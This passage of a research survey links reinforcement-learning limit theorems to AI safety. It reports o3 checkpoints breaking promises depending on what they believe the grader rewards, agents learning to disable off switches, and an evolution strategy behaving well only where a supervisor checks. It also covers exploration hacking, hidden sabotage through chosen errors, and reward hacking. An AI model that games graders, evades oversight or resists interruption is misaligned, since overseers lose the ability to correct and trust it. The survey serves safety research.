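Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of behaviour "rich-get-richer" dynamics and uses it to study how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a more general rule for training with verifiable rewards, in which a response's growth rate is the sum of the effects of training on all the sampled responses, including those to other prompts. Shared parameters can therefore make a response more common even if the model never samples it.

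Some features of training are predictable without such a rule. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the dominant part of the parameter update grows roughly linearly during training, across eight language models and seven algorithms. Extrapolating this growth from early training made runs up to 2.5 times faster while keeping over 96% of reasoning performance. But an extrapolation that preserves the reasoning score can still get a trait wrong, because models with different traits can have the same score.

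Kim and Choi (2026) come closer to forecasting a trait in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small models to write lists of invented syllables or numbers, which a judge model scored. The judge had a hidden preference for one animal, and a matched run used a judge that preferred another. The model being trained received only the scores for its own lists. Of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 17 showed a statistically established shift toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7% between the matched runs.

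To first order, this shift is also a covariance, this time between a list's score and how much the list's probability rises when the model moves toward the animal. The researchers could estimate this covariance before training, and combinations in which it was close to zero showed no transfer. Kim and Choi caution that it describes only the first step, because it can change or reverse as training continues. The two judges also define slightly different rewards, so the change does not strictly preserve the optimum.

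### Early and late checkpoints of one run

The length of a training run can also affect what guides a model's choices. A *reward-seeking* model bases its actions on what it believes will score well. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model that considers cheating on a test but refrains because a grader might notice is reward-seeking without hacking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, this model earns the same reward as one that cares about the task, so training does not favour either.

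In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They took checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

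| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. An engineer who tested only the late model that believed the grader valued honesty would have found it more honest than the early one, although its honesty depended on that belief.

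A late checkpoint might simply learn more from the documents than an early one. To check for such general effects, the researchers also taught models conflicting preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, models increasingly followed the grader's preference over those attributed to users, company leaders or a fictional EU law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, how strongly models favoured one side changed little during training. This suggests that training specifically increased sensitivity to the grader, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

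In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this result with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards. Reward-seeking therefore seems to depend on the details of the training run or the starting model.

### Why a general strategy might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to separately measure each training pressure that makes a trait more common, so that engineers can change the one responsible. The Price equation gives the total effect of reweighting, but the total alone does not show which part of training produced it.

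*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to dominate, even if it starts out very rare. To see how this could work in a simplified case, suppose a habit that is useful in only one environment starts with a weight of 0.1, while a general strategy starts with a weight of 0.001. Each update multiplies the weight of whatever it reinforces by 1.1.

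After 100 updates in one environment, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the habit is still 100 times as strong as the general strategy. If the 100 updates are instead divided equally among 20 environments, each with its own habit, each habit gets five updates and grows by a factor of 1.6. The general strategy benefits from all 100 updates and grows by a factor of about 13,800, which makes it 86 times as strong as any of the habits.

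The calculation assumes that learning the general strategy in one environment strengthens it in all the others. A comment on *Physics of RL* also emphasises this condition. If nothing carries over, the general strategy gets only five updates in each environment and remains 100 times weaker than the local habit.

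## Two safety proposals that rest on limit theorems: interruptible agents and debate

Two AI safety proposals also rest on theorems about learners that have converged. Safe interruptibility aims for agents that learn neither to avoid nor to seek interruption by a human operator. Debate training aims for honest answers by making honesty the best strategy in a game between two AI systems. But an operator may most need to interrupt an agent before it has converged, and a developer has to decide whether to deploy a model after a finite training run.

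### How interruptions change what an agent learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator then shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, trips outside earn 0.5 on average. A robot that maximises its reward will therefore stay inside, although the operator wanted it to fetch boxes. With a different layout, it might learn to block the off switch instead.

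Their remedy treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, and not as an event in the environment. When the operator presses the button, the agent switches to a fixed *interruption policy*, such as standing still. In state s, it therefore takes action a with probability

θI(s)π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s))π(a|s),

where π is the policy it has learned, π_INT is the interruption policy and I(s) is the probability that the state triggers an interruption. The number θ is the probability that the agent obeys. It starts below 1 and rises toward 1 during training.

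An agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, some such schedule for θ lets π eventually become optimal for the uninterrupted task. The agent must learn this policy while the operator keeps interrupting it.

This guarantees that the agent is indifferent to its off switch. An agent that acts as if interruptions never happen has no reason to disable the switch, but it also has no reason to avoid running over the switch if its best route crosses it.

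### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Orseau and Armstrong show the difference with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second state. There it can earn 1 again, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving is best and is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If interruptions occur at least half the time in the second state, moving is worth at most 1.75, less than the 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 from staying forever.

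Q-learning's updates use the highest Q-value in the next state, whatever the agent does there, so interruptions affect which estimates it updates but not the values they move toward. It still learns that moving is worth 2. Sarsa uses the Q-value of the action the agent takes next, which may be the forced one. It learns that moving is worth less than staying and avoids the second state, so it never becomes optimal for the original task.

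Safe Sarsa repairs Sarsa with a small change. It draws the next action for its update from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forces the agent to take a different action.

### What the agent may do before the limit

The proof for Q-learning requires finitely many states, each reachable from every other, as well as bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink at a suitable speed. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while its rate of random exploration falls to zero. A perfectly reliable button can prevent the agent from trying some actions, so θ has to start below 1. For example, if the operator always stops a robot at the edge of a cliff, the robot never learns what its other actions would do there.

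Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that work. In one, the agent explores with probability c/ln t at step t and ignores the button with probability c′/ln t, where c and c′ are constants of at most 1. With both constants at 1, it still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps, and that share would fall to 1% only after about 3 × 10⁴³ steps. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable but slows exploration in the same proportion.

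The other schedule replaces ln t with the square root of the number of visits to the current state. After 10,000 visits, the agent ignores only 1% of presses, but it learns slowly if the operator interrupts often. The earlier two-route agent needed five tries of the better route, or about 100 episodes with 10% exploration, to correct an early mistake. If an interruption forced it onto the worse route at every opportunity, those five tries would take about 12,000 visits under this schedule.

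Until then, interruptions can bias the agent's behaviour. If interruptions keep the agent from exploring beyond some state, its estimates there stay close to their initial values, and low initial values make it avoid the state. The theorem shows that such biases eventually disappear but puts no limit on how long they last.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version, in which the average shortfall tends to zero, for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. No computer could run this agent. They left open whether policy search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Policy search includes the policy gradient methods used to fine-tune language models.

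### The off-switch test

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small test of this theory. An agent walks through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point with each step. In one cell, an interruption occurs half the time and holds the agent in place until the episode ends at 100 steps, for a total score of −100. The agent can prevent this by taking a longer route over a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns more on average, but a safely interruptible agent should ignore the button.

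The researchers trained A2C, a policy gradient method, and Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, with small neural networks for a million steps. They used 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not, which is what the theory predicts for a method based on Q-learning.

Rainbow's result depended on a change that Leike and colleagues had to make to its code. During an interruption, the environment replaced the agent's move left with a move up, which kept it in the same cell. The change made Rainbow learn from the move up instead of the move it had proposed. Otherwise, moving left would have appeared to fail half the time in its data, as if the interruption were part of the corridor.

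They also switched off a standard component of Rainbow that learns from several steps at once, because it uses the agent's actual later actions in the update. They had seen its effect in another test, where a flask of whisky gives the agent 5 points but makes its later moves mostly random, so it takes much longer to reach a gold coin worth 50. Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when it updated over three steps, but drank it when it updated over one, because Q-learning values the next state as if the agent could act perfectly from then on. The indifference that keeps the agent from disabling its off switch also keeps it from learning to avoid damage to itself.

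The off-switch result agrees with the theorem, but the experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions. Rainbow used a neural network instead of a table, its exploration rate stopped falling at 1%, and the chance of an interruption stayed at 50% instead of rising. The proof therefore did not guarantee that this agent would leave the button alone after a million steps.

### Later tests

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between the agents to whether they learn *on-policy*, about the policy they are following, or *off-policy*, about another one. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction does not predict the result. They compared Q-learning with two versions of Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action actually executed, like ordinary Sarsa, while Virtual Sarsa samples the next action from the agent's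 own policy, like Safe Sarsa. Both are on-policy, but only Empirical Sarsa learned to disable the off switch. They also tested an evolution strategy, which searches for policies with a high total reward without using the structure of the problem.

They also designed a test of oversight. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In the simulation, doing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, doing it properly earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

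| Method | Disables the off switch | Chosen setting in the oversight test | Behaviour in simulation | Intended behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | Reality | Does the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

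The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of a switch. An agent that chose reality and always did the task properly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy earns a higher average by behaving well only where the supervisor looks. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

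In the oversight test, all 100 runs of each method produced the policies in the table after 10 million steps. The off-switch results were less stable. After 100 million steps, the probability that Virtual Sarsa would disable the switch was rising again, and individual runs alternated between strategies, probably because the learning rate stayed fixed, while the convergence proof requires it to shrink. Whether the final agent disabled its off switch could therefore depend on when an engineer stopped training.

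An informal experiment by Möhn shows that whether the theorem applies depends on how interruptions enter the data. It interrupted two agents that were balancing a pole on a cart whenever the cart moved more than one unit to the right. Interruptions moved the average position of the Q-learning agent from −0.07 to −0.16, and that of a Sarsa agent from −0.06 to −0.12. The theorem does not apply here because each interruption ended the episode, which changes the task itself, so these shifts do not show that Q-learning is no safer than Sarsa. Möhn considered the results inconclusive, partly because the distribution of positions took so long to settle.

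### Several learners at once

In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car can learn to follow too closely, which stops Adam from interrupting his own car.

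The original definition of safe interruptibility compares an agent with an optimal policy, but with several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that, given the agents' current Q-values, the state and the action, the next update does not depend on the probability of interruption. They also require agents to keep exploring everything. The condition on updates applies at every training step, not just in the limit. It still does not guarantee that agents behave the same with and without interruptions, because interruptions affect which states the agents visit and can steer them toward one of several stable outcomes.

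Q-learners meet the new definition if each agent observes the actions of all the others. If they see only their own actions, they can fail even in a game with one state. Suppose two agents earn 1 when their choices match and 0 otherwise, and interruptions force the second agent to choose differently from the first. The first agent then learns that its choice is bad, when its low reward is actually caused by the interruption of its partner. Sending every agent a signal when an interruption occurs solves this problem, because the agents can discard those steps.

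Exploration gets harder as the number of agents grows. With m agents, the schedule based on visits now uses the mth root of the number of visits. If there are ten agents and the constants are 1, each agent still ignores a quarter of its interruptions in a state after visiting it a million times. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed this schedule for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect faster schedules to work in practice. They left neural networks to future work, warning that a network might overfit the states that interruptions push the agents into.

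### Honesty as the limit of debate training

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made limit theorems part of a wider research programme. The institute is looking for *asymptotic guarantees*, proofs that a training process will produce a system with some property if it has enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. The first property it wants to guarantee is honesty, and its main method is debate.

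In debate training, one AI system proposes an answer and another challenges it. A human judges the debate, and the systems receive opposite rewards. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use a large software change as an example. The challenger claims that one function returns a wrong value. The proposer traces through the function, the challenger disputes a single step, and the argument narrows until it depends on which version of a library is in use. The judge can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

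This works only if the honest side can find the flaw in a false argument. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. A quick test shows both debaters that the claim is false. But the dishonest debater can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. To show which of these claims is false, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time. Such *obfuscated arguments* also appeared in earlier experiments, so the best strategy in a debate is not necessarily honest.

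### A debate with probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game, in which a *prover* breaks its argument into smaller claims and an *estimator* gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one claim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats with that claim, and a human judges the last one. If one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover then has no good bet, so hiding the flaw brings it little reward.

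An honest prover can also lose if its conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims that support it. The theorem therefore requires *stability*, which means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρδ of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the conclusion that most studies find this has ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold has ρ = 100. Unstable arguments make the method less useful, but the estimator can still defeat false ones.

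Under these conditions, the prover answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium where neither side can gain as much as ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ by changing its strategy, where d is the number of levels in the debate. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and five levels, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy only if neither side could gain more than about 0.0000024, on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. A training run could look finished long before it reached that point.

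The proof also does not show how to train the estimator. Its procedure for building a good one needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it on the questions debate is meant to answer. The proof's bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims at each level. For ten claims, this factor is about a billion. Real estimators may be far smaller, but the theorem does not establish that.

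In a July 2026 revision, the researchers corrected an error in the main theorem. The earlier version defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the corrected one uses the overall probability that each claim is wrong.

### The four claims of the safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for, say, 12 hours at a time and returns something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by inventing results.

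| Claim | Role of convergence |
|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game | This is the claim that training has converged |
| In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases | The proof applies only if training has converged |
| The error rate stays below ε during deployment | Training must continue and keep up with new questions |
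| An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | No direct role, but the error rate comes from the other claims |

The evidence for convergence is the weakest part. Buhl and colleagues would check that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable. But the two-action learner described earlier barely improved for hundreds of units of time before it switched to the better action. They also cite a proof that an algorithm can quickly find the equilibrium of a game small enough to write out as a table. Debate between language models is not such a game, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary gradient descent may not find its equilibrium in a realistic time.

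The claim about mistakes in equilibrium also has gaps, because human judges may make systematic errors and a debater may use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. To handle human error, UK AISI assumes that judges are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions, then looks for debate protocols that return "uncertain" whenever those errors could reverse the answer.

### Behaviour that training never reaches

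A model cannot learn from the reward for a behaviour it never tries. In the earlier fine-tuning example, the model missed the better response by chance. Buhl and colleagues worry more about *exploration hacking*, in which a capable model avoids certain behaviour during training so that training will not reinforce it. A debater might, for example, hold back a good counterargument. The game could then settle into a state that looks like an equilibrium but is not one.

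Their safety case therefore needs *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. One idea is to estimate how much reward a trusted model could find with many attempts and compare the trained model's reward with that estimate. Another is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed, and see whether the balance of rewards changes. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to obtain robust guarantees and call this a major gap. They still prefer this problem to detecting hidden goals directly, because a missed reward is easier to define.

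### When a model can choose its errors

Even a converged model would be right only with probability 1 − ε. Learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random across questions. UK AISI points out that in the worst case for safety, the model controls which questions it gets wrong.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1%. Ten of the actions are critical, and errors in any three of those would ruin the project. If errors are random and independent, the chance of ruin is about 1 in 8,800. But an agent that chooses its errors can make ten mistakes, all in critical actions, and ruin the project every time with the same 1% error rate.

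The debate theorem does not remove this problem. Although its stability condition accounts for coordinated errors among the smaller claims in one argument, the final accuracy of 1 − 5ε is an average over questions, and the theorem does not limit which questions the prover gets wrong.

Buhl and colleagues respond by assuming the worst about every error. They try to show that serious sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can get past debate in one session. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from accumulating across sessions, although copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. Statements that are true but misleading could also escape detection. The argument fails if a single action can cause a disaster, because a small error rate is then no protection and retraining comes too late.

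### Why the institute pursues these guarantees anyway

UK AISI thinks experiments on current models may be too weak to justify trust in much more capable ones, while a complete formal proof about a real system may be out of reach. An asymptotic guarantee is a compromise between the two. It narrows the empirical question to whether training has come close enough to the limit, which researchers can study separately. The institute also hopes dividing the argument into precise subproblems will let specialists in fields such as complexity theory and game theory work on them in parallel. It wants to combine the guarantee with tests of a model's behaviour and internal workings, and does not expect the guarantee to be enough by itself.

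Experiments so far only partly support debate. Buhl and colleagues cite studies in which debate helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked. The benefit has not carried over to settings where debaters and judges had much the same information. Most of these experiments used simple debates with few levels, so they do not closely test the theorem. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their safety case is not strong with current techniques.

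Part of this work has since moved outside government. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on both the debate theorem and the safety case at the institute, is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, according to 80,000 Hours. Researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, another research group, founded Resolution in May 2026 with $160 million, according to Built In Charlotte's company profile, *Resolution*. Resolution argues that because AI companies rely on experiments, they leave promising routes to alignment unexplored, especially theoretical ones. It plans to recruit theorists to pursue them.

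## What the cases share and what a guarantee must state to support a safety claim

The cases differ in what comes between the theorem and the trained agent, and in whether a longer run would help.

| Case | What the theorem keeps the same | What differed | Main cause | Would more training close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping in a grid world | Ranking of all policies | Whether the agent learned to reach the goal in 250,000 steps | Speed | Yes, if the agent keeps exploring |
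| Two equally good routes | Ranking of all policies | Which route the agent settled on | Tie between optima | No |
| Humanoid running | Optimal policies, apart from a small discounting error | Leg posture | Early habits, perhaps also the broken condition | Unknown |
| Exploration bonuses repaid on the last step | Optimal policies | The agent stood still | Corrections too large for a network to learn from | Unlikely |
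| KL penalty, rare good response | Formula for the optimum | Whether the model ever wrote the response | Unexplored behaviour, sampling noise | Yes, but the number of samples can be enormous |
| KL penalty, k3 gradient | Formula for the optimum | How common a rare response became | Broken condition | No |
| DPO and PPO | Optimum with unlimited data | Share of safe answers | Responses missing from the data | Not without new responses |
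| Auxiliary losses | Optimum, if the network can do both tasks | Performance on the main task | Restricted optimum | Not without a larger network or a smaller weight |
| Arithmetic hints | The policy that always answers correctly | Whether models copied wrong hints | Speed or restricted optimum | Unclear |
| Interruptible agents | Optimum of the uninterrupted task | Whether Virtual Sarsa disabled its off switch | Broken condition: a learning rate that never shrank | Not at a fixed learning rate |
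| Debate | Accuracy near equilibrium | No direct test yet | Unproven convergence, arguments never tried | Unknown |

### Gaps that more training closes and gaps that it leaves

If slow learning is the only problem, a longer run eventually works, although an engineer may have no way to tell how much longer it has to be. But when two policies earn the same return, the reward carries no information about which one the designer would prefer, so training may never produce the preferred policy, however long it runs.

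When a guarantee's condition is broken, longer training can be harmful. With the reversed KL penalty, the rate of the rare response rises past the intended 13% to 80%, so a run that stopped early could end closer to the intended policy than one that converged.

*RECREG* (2026), which presents a method for keeping agents within safety rules while they learn, reports another kind of failure. It tested two rewards based on potential-based shaping in a grid world. With the first, one learner settled on a suboptimal policy and another collapsed to the safest policy available, which earned no reward. An engineer who measured only safety would have counted the collapsed run as a success. With the second reward, both learners improved.

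### Does an agent pursue the reward that trained it?

These gaps bear on a dispute about what agents learn through reinforcement learning. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that an agent's reward does not automatically become its goal. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, or "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations it used to recognise the rubbish and pick it up. Thoughts about reward played no part in that behaviour, so there is no particular reason to expect training to strengthen them.

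Turner's essay defines a *reward optimizer* strictly, as an agent that reliably chooses the reward when it must choose between getting the reward and completing the task. He doubts that training will produce such agents by default, and he thinks convergence theorems give no reason to expect them. Those theorems typically require the learner to try every action. If human learning met their conditions, he argues, the large reward from an addictive drug would spread back through a person's value estimates until that person crossed the world to take it. People avoid this by never trying the drug, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The proof for interruptible Q-learning also requires the learner to try every action.

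He also mentions reward shaping as a prominent counterexample to the idea that rewards express what a designer ultimately values. Designers add a potential to change what the agent learns first, not because they value the potential itself.

In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent does select for policies that earn more reward. If a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will outperform trying to complete the task, at least when the two lead to different actions. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that they constantly do when humans give the ratings, because a model can almost always score slightly better by considering what the rater will like.

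Steve Byrnes emphasised the order of events, since an agent might early on come to want the completed task, while task and reward still coincide, and later avoid experiences that would change that desire. Christiano thought this could work only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice. Richard Ngo agreed with Byrnes that exploration is important, and asked why optimal policies should be the most important case, since an agent may acquire other goals before it converges.

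Another objection concerns the essay's scope. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner added a note in 2023 saying that his essay addresses policy gradient methods, such as PPO, that do not use a model of the environment.

He has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he accepts that language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about it from the start. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one. He distinguishes reward optimizers from models that find unintended solutions, such as writing the expected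 test answers directly into a program. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter replied that models like o3 may still be coming to want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to the user's intention.

The o3 experiments support part of Christiano's case. Højmark and colleagues proposed that training on outcomes drives reward-seeking, because tracking the grader is a reliable strategy under almost any reward function. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. This is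 evidence against the view that thoughts about reward play little part in what training strengthens. It does not show that the model seeks reward for its own sake, because the experiments' definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that seeks the grader's approval as a means to something else.

The participants agree on more than their argument suggests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that a model could score highly in training whether it pursues reward, follows a collection of context-dependent habits or has an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. The two equally good routes are a small example of the same problem. If two policies act alike in every training episode, a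 theorem about returns in those episodes cannot distinguish between them.

Limit theorems are useful whichever side of this dispute is right, because they describe behaviour without assuming that the agent wants anything. Rewarding the bicycle agent for each lap would strengthen its circling whether or not it pursued reward as a goal, and more training would make the habit stronger. Following the shaping theorem removes this fault. Orseau and Armstrong's analysis exposed a fault in Sarsa that no amount of training would fix, and an analysis of debate can reveal a game in which dishonest play wins.

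However, a proof that a method's optimum is bad is a strong reason not to use the method. A proof that the optimum is good is a weaker reason to use it, because it rules out only one way the method can fail.

### What a guarantee has to state

A safety claim concerns one trained policy and the tasks it will face. Skalse and colleagues provide a way to check whether a theorem can support such a claim. If a theorem guarantees that some object, such as the ranking of policies, stays the same, then anything computed from that object alone also stays the same. The ranking determines the best policy, but not the policy that a run produces after 10,000 steps, which also depends on the random seed, the network and the learning rate.

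To support a safety claim, a guarantee therefore has to state:

- whether it preserves the optimal policies, the ranking of policies or the actual differences in return between them;
- its conditions on the implementation, such as the gradient estimate, the treatment of episode endings and the kind of network;
- a limit ε on the shortfall in return after a given amount of training, and the probability δ that a run exceeds it;
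- how much return each kind of harm costs;
- the range of tasks for which all this holds.

Bahrpeyma's summary of shaping theorems lists some of these items, including the information a learner must have at each moment and whether each theorem applies to neural networks. Most of the theorems don't cover how a network learns.

The first item affects whether ε means anything for the original task. In the earlier example, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 under one function and 1, 0 and 0.9 under another. Both functions have the same optimal policy, but an agent that always takes the second action is within 0.1 of the optimum under the first function and falls short by 1 under the other. Potential-based shaping preserves all differences in return, so ε carries over unchanged. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 preserves the ranking, but a shortfall of 0.01 on the new scale is 0.1 on the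 old one.

### From a shortfall in return to a rate of harm

Suppose a policy's expected return is within ε of the optimum J*, and each harmful episode loses at least c relative to J*. If no episode can earn more than J*, and a share h of episodes is harmful, then

J* − ε ≤ expected return ≤ J* − ch,

which gives h ≤ ε/c. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.05, harm can occur in up to 20% of episodes. To bring that down to one episode in 1,000, the engineer would need ε = 0.00005 or a reward that penalises the harm more heavily. If harm costs nothing, the bound disappears. An agent that tramples the flower bed in every episode can have a shortfall of exactly zero.

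The condition that no episode earns more than J* matters when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action always earns 0.5, while a gamble earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 0.5, so an agent that always gambles is optimal. Yet half of its episodes earn 0.5 less than J*, and the formula would wrongly cap that share at zero.

The remedy is to specify the loss for actions instead of outcomes. An action's loss is the optimal value of the state minus the action's optimal Q-value, and a policy's shortfall equals the expected discounted sum of its actions' losses. If every harmful action loses at least c and there is no discounting, the expected number of harmful actions per episode is at most ε/c. Discounting weakens this limit for later harm. At γ = 0.99, a loss at step 100 counts for 37% of its size, so the 20% limit becomes 55%.

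The engineer also needs to know ε. A plateau in the reward is poor evidence that ε is small, as the slow two-action learner showed. A known maximum reward is more useful. If no response can earn more than 1 and the model averages 0.99, its average shortfall is at most 0.01, whatever the best policy is and whether or not training has converged. But this limits only the average, and a model that can choose its errors may make them where they do the most damage.

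### What a measured KL allows

A KL limit has the advantage of applying to any checkpoint. Let A be any set of responses, such as all those that contain a dangerous instruction. Let q be the probability of A under the reference policy and p its probability under the trained one. The KL divergence then splits into parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) + p·KL(inside A) + (1 − p)·KL(outside A).

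The last two terms compare how the policies distribute probability among the responses inside A and among those outside it. Neither can be negative, so the first two terms together cannot exceed the measured KL. Solving for p gives the highest rate a behaviour can have reached. The table gives this maximum for a behaviour that the reference policy produces once in a million responses.

| KL from the reference, in nats | Highest possible rate |
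|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 or more | 100% |

At 10 nats, for example, p = 0.76 gives 0.76 × ln(760,000) + 0.24 × ln(0.24) ≈ 10.29 − 0.34 = 9.95, just within the limit. The bound is tight, because a policy can reach it by making A more common and changing nothing else. Wang and colleagues' PPO runs performed best at about 27 nats. At that KL, any behavior found in more than about two in a trillion of the reference's responses could appear in every response.

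Engineers usually report an average KL over many prompts, which can hide large changes on a few. An average of 0.1 nats can mean 10 nats on one prompt in 100 and no change on the rest. They also estimate the KL from samples, so the limit is only as reliable as the estimate.

### Trials without a failure

Testing can put an upper limit on a model's failure rate without a theorem about training. If a model fails at rate r, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%, so 3,000 trials without a failure rule out rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, the limit at this confidence level is roughly 3/n, so ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

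The limit applies to the distribution of tasks in the test. It extends to deployment if the engineer can bound how far the deployment distribution differs from the test distribution. If no situation is more than ten times as common in deployment as in testing, the limit rises to 1%. No such factor exists for a model that can recognise a test, because some situations in deployment never occur in testing.

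Further training also weakens the test result, but the KL bound limits how much. If the tests show a failure rate of at most 0.1%, and fine-tuning then moves the model 0.1 nats from the tested version, the rate could be as high as 3.7%.

All this concerns one trained model. To make a claim about a training method, the engineer has to count training runs, however many trials each model passes. If none of ten runs goes wrong, the failure rate across runs could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs with no failures.

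### Bounds on finite training

The hardest item on the list is ε after a fixed amount of training. Some theoretical results bound the *regret*, the total shortfall in expected return that a learner builds up over a series of episodes. If harmful actions lose at least c as defined above, dividing the regret bound by c also gives a bound on the expected number of harmful actions during training.

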